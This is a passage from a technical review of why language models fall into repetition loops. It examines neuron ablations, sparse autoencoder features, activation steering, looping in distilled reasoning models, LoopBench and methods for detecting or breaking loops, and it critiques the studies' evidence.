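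The joint result doesn't establish such an order. If recall on the repetition task starts at 100%, removing the heads leaves about 23% and removing the neurons leaves about 57%. If the two effects were independent, removing both would leave 0.23 × 0.57 = 13%, which isn't far from what Doan and colleagues observed. And if the heads worked only through these neurons, removing the neurons should have no further effect once the heads were removed.

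Stolfo and colleagues tested more directly whether induction heads activate these neurons by switching off the heads in GPT-2 Small. Disabling one induction head sharply lowered the activity of the strongest entropy neuron during a repeated sequence, and disabling two more brought it close to its level before the repetition. Induction heads can therefore activate neurons in the final layer, though this neuron reduced the model's confidence in the repeat.

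### Can one reduce loops without paying for it?

Doan and colleagues also switched off the same components in 100 texts that had begun to loop. Removing late neurons cut the number of loops by up to 40%. Removing 3% of the induction heads also reduced loops sharply, but removing more heads brought some back. Removing random heads reduced looping to some extent too.

Because late neurons and induction heads also matter for learning from examples, Doan and colleagues recommend switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers instead. This also reduced looping, and it only slightly reduced the model's performance on the classification tasks.

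To test the recommendation, they measured translation from Czech, German and Chinese into English using BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Turning off 250 middle neurons changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores by −0.8 to +0.2 points, while turning off 250 late neurons lowered them by 3.6 to 12.0 points. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, turning off the late neurons made a difference only if the prompt contained examples. In that case, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.889 to 0.857.

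The trade-off is much less clear in the two other models tested. Switching off late neurons changed the BLEU scores of Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B by between −0.8 and +2.9 points, so translation often improved. According to the paper's text, another measure, which compares meaning, fell in 17 of 18 late-layer tests, but its table shows a fall in only 11. Switching off middle neurons looks safer in Llama-3.1-8B, but in the other two models even switching off late neurons did little damage to translation.

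### When one neuron has several functions

Switching off a neuron might end a loop and also make the model worse at learning from examples. Looping and learning from examples might both depend on the same copying, as Yan and colleagues' account of in-context learning implies. The neuron might also have two unrelated functions, or switching it off might have damaged the network in a way that disrupted both behaviors. An ablation that sets the neuron to zero gives the same result in all three cases.

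Neurons that are active during repetition can also have other functions. Hiraoka and Inui identified the Japanese model's repetition neurons using Japanese loops, then switched them off while the model processed ordinary English. Switching off even a small number made its predictions substantially worse. The English text contained no loops, so the neurons must have been contributing something else, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that they have a different role in English. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others.

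Setting a neuron to zero removes all its functions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that zero isn't necessarily a component's resting value. One alternative is to hold the neuron at its average from before the loop. For the invented neuron, that means lowering it from 0.8 to 0.1, which removes the rise but keeps its ordinary activity. Even this may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any intervention on an internal component does so, because the altered value is no longer consistent with the values around it.

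Haider and colleagues propose changing a neuron only when its activation is in the range associated with the unwanted concept. They found that different concepts tend to produce ranges with little overlap, and that editing by range did considerably less unintended damage than switching off whole neurons. Applied to loops, the method would leave the hypothetical neuron unchanged when its activation is 0.1 and change it when its activation is 0.8.

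Whether this would spare in-context learning depends on how active the neuron is when the model processes a prompt full of worked examples. Such a prompt is also repetitive, and if it drives the neuron to 0.8, the range can't distinguish useful repetition from a loop. Mahaut and Franzon found that some attention heads behave differently in natural loops than when the model copies from a prompt, which is some reason to hope that neurons do too.

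## Sparse autoencoder features that raise or lower repetition

Changing a neuron affects all its functions, so some researchers edit directions in the model's activations instead. The usual explanation for why one neuron has several functions is superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

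Suppose a vector has two entries but has to represent three features, with the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both d₁ and d₃ change the first entry, so you can't tell from that entry alone which is present. The vector (3, 4) could be 3·d₁ + 4·d₂, or it could be 5·d₃. If most features are absent most of the time, 5·d₃ is the better guess because it needs only one feature.

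A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to make such guesses. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, often the residual stream at one layer. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used SAEs to look for features behind loops. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature activations:

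f(x) = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is much longer than x, but nearly all its entries are zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. To steer the model with feature i, one adds its direction to the activation at a chosen strength λ:

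x′ = x + λ · dᵢ

The steering direction comes from the decoder because the encoder's weights serve to tell features apart and may pick up more than the feature itself, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains. That paper steers by clamping, which holds a feature's activation at a fixed value instead of adding to it.

### Searching for repetition features

Yao and colleagues used published SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The one for Llama has about 32,000 features per layer, so they first narrowed the search to a few layers. They gave the model a text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and compared two possible next tokens, "Jack" and "Jackson". Each token has a direction u in the residual stream that raises its logit, and the difference between the two directions shows how much a layer favours the repeat:

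contribution(layer) = residual(layer) · (u(Jack) − u(Jackson))

They used eight such prompts and found that middle and final layers contributed most. They kept two layers per model, including layer 9 of GPT-2 small and layer 29 of Llama. The measure counts only a layer's direct contribution to predicting "Jack", so, like Mahaut and Franzon's measure for heads, it can miss a layer that matters only through its effect on later layers.

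They then stimulated the features in these layers one at a time, asked the model questions, and scored its answers for repetition. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the answers scored 0.4 or more.

To choose a score, they had created 5,500 artificially repetitive texts and found that a measure based on single words best separated these from normal text. The paper doesn't give the value of a weight in its formula, but three of the answers it prints with their scores fit a simpler rule, in which the score is the share of words that have already appeared. This is Li and colleagues' rep-2 with single words instead of pairs.

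For example, one answer about the Vatican has 31 words, five of which repeat an earlier "the", "of" or "is", so its score is 5/31 = 0.16. Normal prose therefore doesn't score zero. The rule also ignores word order, so a loop gets the same score as its words in shuffled order.

The threshold of 0.4 came from human judgments of 100 pairs of texts. In one of these texts, a feature for exclamations made the model write a plea for help and a statement that it was confused, then repeat both sentences word for word. Oddly, the evaluator marked this text, which scored 0.35, as not repetitive.

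### Turning the features up and down

Stimulating all of a layer's repetition features together raised the score sharply, while stimulating the same number of other features barely changed it. To deactivate a feature, Yao and colleagues set its activation to 0.01. The table covers two of their three question sets. The enumeration questions ask for lists, which make repetition more likely, and the natural questions are simple factual ones.

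| Model, layer and questions | No change | Other features stimulated | Repetition features stimulated | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9, enumeration | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9, natural | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24, enumeration | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24, natural | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
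| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29, enumeration | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29, natural | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

A few features produced much of the effect. In layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the strongest tenth of the repetition features (at most about three) raised the score on enumeration questions from 0.37 to 0.55.

Deactivating the features reduced repetition on enumeration questions but had almost no effect on natural ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that deactivation works only where the model was already repeating itself. Their measure would produce the same pattern, because words like "the" keep the score of normal text near 0.15, so it can't fall much further.

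A lower score also doesn't guarantee a better answer. When Yao and colleagues asked GPT-2 small for famous English songs, it kept listing "The Godfather". Deactivating the repetition features stopped this, but one of the new lists credited Eminem with a song called "Gone With the Wind" from 1975–76. Ivgi and colleagues had also found that raising the temperature led to less repetition but more made-up content.

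In another example, Llama had to list names beginning with A and kept repeating the same six. After Yao and colleagues deactivated ten features related to names, it added only "Anna" to the three names in the question, then asked the reader for more. The score fell from 0.62 to 0.13. Yao and colleagues judge that the quality of the answers didn't suffer, but here the model avoided the loop by leaving the list unfinished.

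Ordinary sampling sometimes did as well. On enumeration questions, GPT-2 small scored 0.13 both with deactivated features and with top-k sampling.

### A signal of repetition or a disruption?

Yao and colleagues chose the features because stimulating them made answers repetitive, so some of the reported effect is guaranteed. Its size is probably exaggerated, since a search through thousands of features also picks up some that scored high by luck. Testing the features on different questions from those used to choose them would have shown how much of the effect remains.

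The comparison with "other features" has a similar weakness, because Yao and colleagues drew them from features that had scored below 0.4 when stimulated and so had already failed to cause much repetition. The deactivation results are more independent, because the features weren't chosen for their effect when deactivated, but the main table has no control that deactivates the same number of other features.

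The features also changed with the questions. In layer 29 of Llama, the three question sets yielded 26 different repetition features, only one of which appeared for all three sets. A general signal of repetition should appear whatever the questions are about.

The feature that appeared each time has a label about formal mathematical expressions. Yao and colleagues found that most features that recurred in at least two question sets concerned names, time or mathematics, with names the most common. This may reflect a link with copying, which Li and colleagues found most helpful for words tied to a text's subject. But features about names and numbers may be common among SAE features in general, and Yao and colleagues don't report how common they are.

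Stimulating a feature may also have quite a different effect from what its label suggests, because a label such as "names" usually describes the texts in which the feature is active. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output.

Two of Yao and colleagues' examples show how different these effects can be. One feature, labelled as names in a speaking context, made the model repeatedly copy the user's question about negative distance. Another, for durations and periods of time, made Gemma answer a physics question with "period period period", followed by "span" and "duration". These words are related to the feature, and the model would probably have written them whatever the context contained. Yao and colleagues count both as repetition features, although only the first resembles the sentence loops that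 models fall into by themselves.

Some features may cause repetition only because steering with them damages the model's computation. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models with features unrelated to the question, and strong steering produced nonsense or repetition. They also found that the workable steering strength varies by feature, so a single strength is too high for some and too low for others. The other features in Yao and colleagues' table had little effect, so the steering strength used there was not too high for most features. It could still have been too high for a dozen out of 32,000, and a search for repetitive output would pick out those features.

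Several tests could tell these possibilities apart.

| Test | Signal that drives repetition | Feature for a subject, such as time | Disruptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record when it is active | in loops on any subject | in texts on its subject | no link with loops |
| Stimulate it in a varied text | model copies a phrase from the context | model repeats words on that subject | output breaks down, sometimes into repetition |
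| Return it to its normal level in a spontaneous loop | many loops end | few loops on other subjects end | little change |

A feature could also represent that the model is repeating itself without causing the repetition. A feature that works like the entropy neuron in GPT-2 small would pass the first test and fail the others. Researchers need recordings from many kinds of loop to show that the model represents repetition, and they also need an intervention to show that the feature sustains the loop.

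### Features from loops the model wrote itself

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the team behind the Qwen models, comes closer to passing these tests. The team began with responses in which a model had fallen into endless repetition on its own. For each repeated token, they compared feature activations at its first and last occurrences, and selected the features that had risen most. Since both measurements are taken on the same token, its identity can't explain the rise.

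The features stayed near zero throughout responses without repetition, which suggests that their higher activation at the last occurrence of repeated text isn't just due to its later position. In a looping response from Qwen3-8B, one feature rose sharply around the onset of the loop and remained high, while a randomly chosen feature did not.

Amplifying the features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it. The team had selected the features only by their rise in activation, not by their effect on repetition as in Yao and colleagues' study.

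The features linked to endless repetition were also highly active when a model repeated a user's question on request or reproduced the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected to find separate features for endless and legitimate repetition, but these features seem to track repetition or copying in general. Suppressing them all the time might therefore make it harder for a model to quote accurately, much as switching off late repetition neurons made Llama-3.1-8B worse at learning from examples.

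*Qwen-Scope* also uses the features in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores given to its own responses. Loops are so rare at this stage that the model has little chance to learn to avoid them, so the team steers one response in each group into repetition and includes it as a bad example. They first tried steering the model toward better answers, but this worked poorly, and they note that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour.

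### How reliable are SAE features?

All these studies assume that the SAE has found directions the model uses. In the example with three directions, the SAE would describe (3, 4) as 5·d₃ even if the network had combined d₁ and d₂. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often SAEs find the right directions by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of these directions, and some directions occurred far more often than others.

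The four types of SAE tested all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were mostly the ones that occurred most often. A feature specific to endless loops would be rare in normal text, so an SAE could easily miss it. A feature shared with legitimate repetition would be much more common, which may be why the Qwen team found that kind.

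Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with SAEs that they had partly fixed at random values, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version, whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They also tested whether an edit could change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. On this test, the partly random version scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

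Training could adjust these random directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with another at a right angle to the start, so training could still change it considerably. When the directions were completely frozen, scores on the editing test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training. Training therefore improved editing, but even random directions allowed a fair amount of successful editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

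Yao and colleagues' search for repetition features could be checked by running it again on an SAE with frozen random directions and counting how many features reach a score of 0.4. If about a dozen did, the original dozen would be no evidence that the model has features for repetition. The evidence for Qwen-Scope's features depends less on this check, because their activation also rises in spontaneous loops, but a frozen SAE might produce features that do this too. Korznikov and colleagues found that some features with randomly fixed activation patterns still responded to recognizable concepts.

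### Models that recover while researchers steer them

Steering sometimes fails because the model returns to its task while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues studied this by asking five models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while adding an unrelated feature at every token. They set each feature's strength so that a model's first attempt would average about 30 out of 100. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the responses and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over.

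In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and began again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In about half of those, the last attempt was better than the first, so it recovered in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a second attempt.

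The difference between models is hard to interpret because, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, it could come from size, architecture or training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, although its SAE came from layer 50, because this gave clearer results. Recovery doesn't seem to depend on the SAE, since steering with directions taken from Wikipedia article titles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%.

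A model that starts over might have detected the interference in its activations, or it might only have reacted to the irrelevant text it had written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when steering stayed on. About 95% of its new attempts were better than the first, compared with about 50% under steering. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful correction less likely.

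Once the model has started over, the new, relevant text might be enough to keep it on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 successful recoveries. Steered responses scored 8.7 for relevance with no prefix and 30.4 when they continued a relevant opening as long as the corrected text. The corrected text itself scored 54.5. They conclude that recent relevant text explains about half of the improvement and something else explains the rest. But they chose the 447 cases because the correction succeeded and did not select the other continuations this way, so some of the remaining half could come from the selection.

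McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in recovery by comparing responses paired with their own questions to responses paired with the wrong ones, and found 26. Setting these to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero gave 4.2%. The random features were active about as often and as strongly as the 26, which makes this a stricter control than the one in Yao and colleagues' study. On 20 new questions, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three recoveries with about 240 responses in each condition. About half of the 26 features were no more active on irrelevant text than on relevant text, so the researchers avoid calling them detectors.

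Prompting or training a model to correct itself can make it start over more often without making the new attempts more successful. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the success rate per correction stayed about the same. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial self-corrections had a similar effect.

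The study doesn't show how models leave loops, because McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 to limit repetitive output. But the difference between detecting a problem and correcting it may help explain doom loops, in which a model can write that it is looping and still keep repeating itself. Steering continued to affect Llama after it had detected its mistake. In a loop, the repeated text likewise stays in the context and may continue to make further repetition more likely.

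## Loops in long chains of reasoning

Under steering, Llama sometimes got back to its task by writing that it had made a mistake and starting over. Reasoning models do this routinely. Before answering, they write out a long chain of reasoning, restating the problem, checking earlier steps and abandoning approaches that fail, because their training text contains many examples of this. Doing so is useful, but it returns the reasoning to an earlier point each time, and the next attempt may repeat the last.

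Loops became rarer in ordinary chat models as the models grew and their training data improved, but they returned in models that reason at length. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4, a chat model from Microsoft, barely loops on contest mathematics, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained on long chains of reasoning, loops in 43% of its responses under greedy decoding.

### Students that loop more than their teacher

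Developers make many small reasoning models by distillation, training a small model (the student) on chains generated by a larger one (the teacher). The two OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues tested these three models and six others on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They generated 20 chains per problem for each model at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. The table gives the results at temperature 0.

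| Model | Chains that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

At temperature 0, the 20 chains for each problem are nearly identical, so each percentage is based on closer to 60 independent observations than 1,200. The smaller OpenThinker3 still loops on about 18 problems, compared with two or three for its teacher.

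Within each family, larger models looped less, and every model looped less at higher temperatures. Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hardest third and 13% of the easiest third. The Phi-4 models were the exception, apparently because they often got stuck after finding the answer, repeating that they would now present it. This happens more on problems they can solve. The differences by size and between student and teacher also appeared on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

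Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference in how often student and teacher loop to errors in learning, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. This convincingly explains the difference, but not which errors matter or why the teacher loops at all.

### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues used their toy navigation task to see how such errors could produce a loop. In the task, a start point leads to a junction, where five paths branch off to different ends, one of which is the goal. A small transformer receives the list of connections, with the places randomly relabelled each time, and has to write out a walk to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes one place closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump represents backtracking or restating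 the problem.

Only the junction is difficult, because every other point has just one way forward. To choose correctly at the junction, the model would have to trace a path back from the goal. Earlier research had shown that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn this.

Suppose a learner can't tell n possible right moves apart. If p is the probability of the jump in the training data, q₀ the probability the learner gives the jump and qᵢ the probability it gives the i-th path, its average loss is

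loss = −p · log q₀ − (1 − p) · (1/n) · Σᵢ log qᵢ

and the loss is lowest at

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

If p = 0.3 and there are five paths, the jump back to the start has probability 0.3 and each path forward has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. The training walks moved forward more than twice as often as they jumped back, but the jump is the most probable single move, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but it happens because the forward probability is divided among the paths, and it doesn't require anything like caution in the model.

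A real transformer looped in much the same way, even though it can also use the history of the walk, which this idealized learner ignores. With four-step paths, greedy walks often alternated between start and junction and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. With two-step paths, the same network learned the right choice and did not loop.

Limited capacity had a similar effect. On the two-step version with a larger set of labels, a 12-layer model never returned from the junction to the start under greedy decoding. A 2-layer model did so 10.35 times per walk on average, and a 1-layer model 52.96 times. The small models also gave the jump a probability above the correct 0.3 (an average of 0.36 and 0.53 per walk), which the formula doesn't predict. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks overestimate the probability of moves that are common and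 easy to learn.

These corrected figures come from models that Pipis and colleagues retrained after a reader noticed that the original training had treated padding tokens as real text. Their main conclusions still held.

### The same choice at every return

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to its end and go back to the start if the goal isn't there. An ideal model would give each path a probability of 0.2 at the junction. The trained model's errors were only around 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned. Under greedy decoding, it took its most-visited path 11.84 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44.43% of cases.

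Pipis and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier choice, as in self-reinforcement, by also recording the path it ranked second, which greedy decoding never takes. That path was the same on consecutive visits 60.29% of the time, compared with 80.46% for the path ranked first. If the errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 20%. The model's bias therefore persists even where it has no earlier choice to copy.

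These loops may not come from errors in learning. Even a model that learned perfectly would give an exact five-way tie between paths, and a program that always broke the tie the same way would loop forever. The training walks don't contain the information required for greedy decoding to choose which path to try next.

Adding a little of that information solved the problem. Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of every path the walk had already tried by 0.1 and split the removed probability equally among the untried paths. After one failure, the failed path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225. A model trained on such walks never took the same path twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

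The two mechanisms can combine to make a failed attempt more likely to be repeated. In a version with ten paths, the teacher takes the right path with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the student can't tell the paths apart until it has tried one. After a failure, it can recognize the failed path as a wrong one the teacher sometimes takes, and gives it 0.125. The other nine paths share the remaining 0.875, about 0.097 each, so the path that has just failed is now the most probable. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the 16.89 visits to the favourite path and the 15.0% greedy success rate they observed.

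### Why a higher temperature leaves chains too long

Temperature changes how a program picks from a model's probabilities but doesn't correct those probabilities. In one version of the hard navigation task, the training walks jump back with probability 0.3, take the right path with 0.5 and take each of the four wrong ones with 0.05. A student that can't tell the paths apart gives each one 0.14. The table applies the temperature formula to these probabilities at the junction.

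| Temperature | Student jumps back | Student takes the right path | Perfect learner takes the right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 71% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 50% |

At temperature 1 the student no longer gets stuck, but it needs about seven visits to the junction for each correct choice, while the perfect learner needs two. The real network showed a similar difference. Its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and 72.25% of the network's walks reached the goal within the token limit. The perfect learner does best with no randomness.

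Where the errors were small, a higher temperature was enough. In the task with five equally likely paths, walks at temperature 1 averaged 29.56 tokens, compared with 29.92 for the teacher's.

The OpenThinker3 students behaved more like the first case. At high temperatures they rarely looped but still wrote longer chains than QwQ-32B. One would expect this if they still gave too little probability to the steps that make progress, although weaker models might write longer chains for other reasons. Pipis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding short hints to the training chains at points that are hard for students.

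### Looking for the mechanisms in real chains

A proof has no list of five paths, which makes it much harder to tell which steps a real model is choosing between. So Pipis and colleagues took two looping chains from OpenThinker3-1.5B, cut each one where the looping began, and had both the student and the teacher continue it.

One was the puzzle about pairs of letters, in which the student kept restating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. Of 50 continuations sampled from each model at temperature 0.7, another model, GPT-5, judged that 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's contained a key insight. The student clearly gives too little probability to useful steps. According to the theory, it spreads the rest over steps it can't tell apart, but this hasn't been tested.

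The other problem was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student left the last digit out of a sum, concluded that this digit had to be 0, recognized the contradiction and started again. It then made the same mistake several more times. When both models continued from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 continuations and the student in 19 of 50.

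Later in that chain, the student was looking for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all of them, then kept checking them and never moved on. The teacher also got stuck at this point, in all five greedy continuations. Its weights hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the text it was continuing, which now contained thousands of words of confused repetition. Errors in the student's learning may start a loop, but once the loop is in the context, a better model can repeat it too. These two chains were hand-picked, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

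### Loops of digits and loops of statements

Many models loop too rarely on contest problems for a detailed study. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues therefore built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops. Three of its seven tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of digits, such as long division. The other four involve logic or search, such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

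They count a numerical loop when a repeated group of digits fills more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop when the model repeats whole sentences. The two respond differently to randomness. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, statement loops fell from 61.43% of responses at temperature 0.1 to 44.86% at 0.6 and 3.86% at 1.0. Numerical loops fell from 30.64% to 17.14%, then only to 14.86%. In Phi-4-reasoning they became more common, rising from 19.71% to 38.86%. (The settings also let the sampler consider more candidates at higher temperatures, so temperature isn't the only difference.)

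Numerical loops were common in every kind of model, but statement loops occurred mostly in models trained to reason. At temperature 0.6, the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a numerical loop rate of 17.90% and no statement loops. Among commercial services with reasoning switched on, the combined rate ranged from 4.71% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 23.43% for MiMo-V2-Flash.

Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures partly resolve the conflict. For the distilled Qwen models at temperature 0.6, the total looping rate falls from 62.00% at 7 billion parameters to 56.29% at 14 billion and 50.00% at 32 billion. For the Qwen3 family, it stays near 30% at every size. Size probably has an effect when small models struggle to learn from the same chains as large ones, but one that is hard to see in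 comparisons between families. Distillation doesn't always lead to heavy looping. A later DeepSeek distillation into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model looped in 15.43% of responses, about half as often as Qwen's own reasoning model of that size.

LoopBench's rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, partly because some of its problems are faulty. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which the detection rule would probably count as a loop. Another asks for a path through a grid in which each move changes the sum of the coordinates by 1. The sum has to go from 0 to 36, but every point where it is 3 is blocked, so no path exists. In a third, logicians standing in a row fail for 35 rounds to work out their own numbers, although each could do it at once by subtracting the numbers they can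 see from the row's total, which they know.

It is unclear how many of the 700 problems have such faults. A model that loops on an impossible problem has still failed, but by never concluding that there is no solution. The model that looped in 62.00% of its LoopBench responses looped in 6.67% of its responses to the 2025 AIME problems.

### What changes inside the model

Duan and colleagues examined two models' hidden states, the values of the residual stream at each layer. Inside a statement loop, they compared the state for a token, such as the "But" that opens a sentence, with the state for the same token one cycle earlier. The cosine similarity between the two rose to nearly 1 as the loop went on. A linear classifier could also tell states inside a loop from normal ones with over 99% accuracy.

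Both findings are probably consequences of the loop. A network that receives nearly the same recent text will compute nearly the same values, whatever caused the repetition. The classifier only has to detect that the text is repetitive, which a program could do from the text alone.

The sentences before the repetition are more informative. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. In the chains they show, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters well before it repeated a sentence word for word. For example, sentences about thinking differently and about having misread the problem fell into one cluster. The model was already repeating ideas in different words, as in the puzzle about letters. But the clusters group sentences by content, so a careful reader might notice the same pattern in the text, and the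 result doesn't show that the states cause the loop.

Duan and colleagues conclude that the peak in attention to words such as "But" and "Wait" just before a statement loop causes the loop. But these words also become more frequent at that point, so their larger share of attention may only reflect their number. If each "Wait" receives 0.5% of the attention, ten of them receive 5% and twenty receive 10%. The researchers also didn't alter the attention to test whether the loop would still form.

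The paper attributes the persistence of loops to a V-shaped attention pattern, in which heads attend mostly to the first tokens of the text and the most recent ones. When the recent text is repetitive, the heads attend mostly to copies of earlier text. But the same pattern occurs in normal text, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't distinguish a loop from good reasoning. It may explain why repetition persists once something else has started it.

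### Predicting a loop before it starts

A signal that merely accompanies a loop can still be useful if it appears early enough. Duan and colleagues give each sentence i a score xᵢ from the linear classifier and keep a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal chains. If r is 1 and four sentences score 0, 3, 3 and 0, the total after each sentence is 0, 2, 4 and 3. Consecutive high scores therefore add up, while the effect of an isolated one fades. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five.

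They tested this on eight models, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal chains for each. Depending on the model, the alarm went off before 64% to 76% of loops. It came 37 to 51 sentences early on average, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of normal chains. Letting a single high total trigger the alarm caught more loops (72% to 86%) but raised the false alarm rate to 40% to 62%.

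The false alarm rate, which the paper describes as low, would be a serious problem in practice because most chains don't loop. Suppose 100 of 1,500 chains loop, about the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on AIME problems. At that model's 74% detection rate and 24% false alarm rate, the method would catch 74 loops and interrupt 336 normal chains, so only about 18% of its alarms would be correct.

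Duan and colleagues also tried inserting a sentence that told the model to conclude and give its answer. For statement loops in the same model, 80% of chains finished their reasoning when the sentence came after the repetition had begun, and 88% when it came in response to the early warning. They did not measure whether the answers were right. The experiment is also a weak test of their account of attention, since a new instruction can redirect a model for many reasons.

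### Removing the repeated text from the stored context

A more direct test is to stop the heads from attending to the repeated text. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step, and a head can only attend to tokens in this cache. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks loops by deleting entries from it.

They argue that loops persist because some heads lock onto a short stretch of recent text. In the models they study, an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens and not on their absolute positions. If a loop has a period of P tokens, and the queries and keys repeat along with the text, then

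score(t, i) ≈ score(t − P, i − P),

where t is the current position and i the position it attends to. Each cycle therefore attends to the previous one just as that one attended to the cycle before it. This explains how a loop can remain stable, but not how it begins, because the derivation assumes that the queries and keys already repeat. The direct evidence for locked heads is a set of attention maps from selected heads in four layers.

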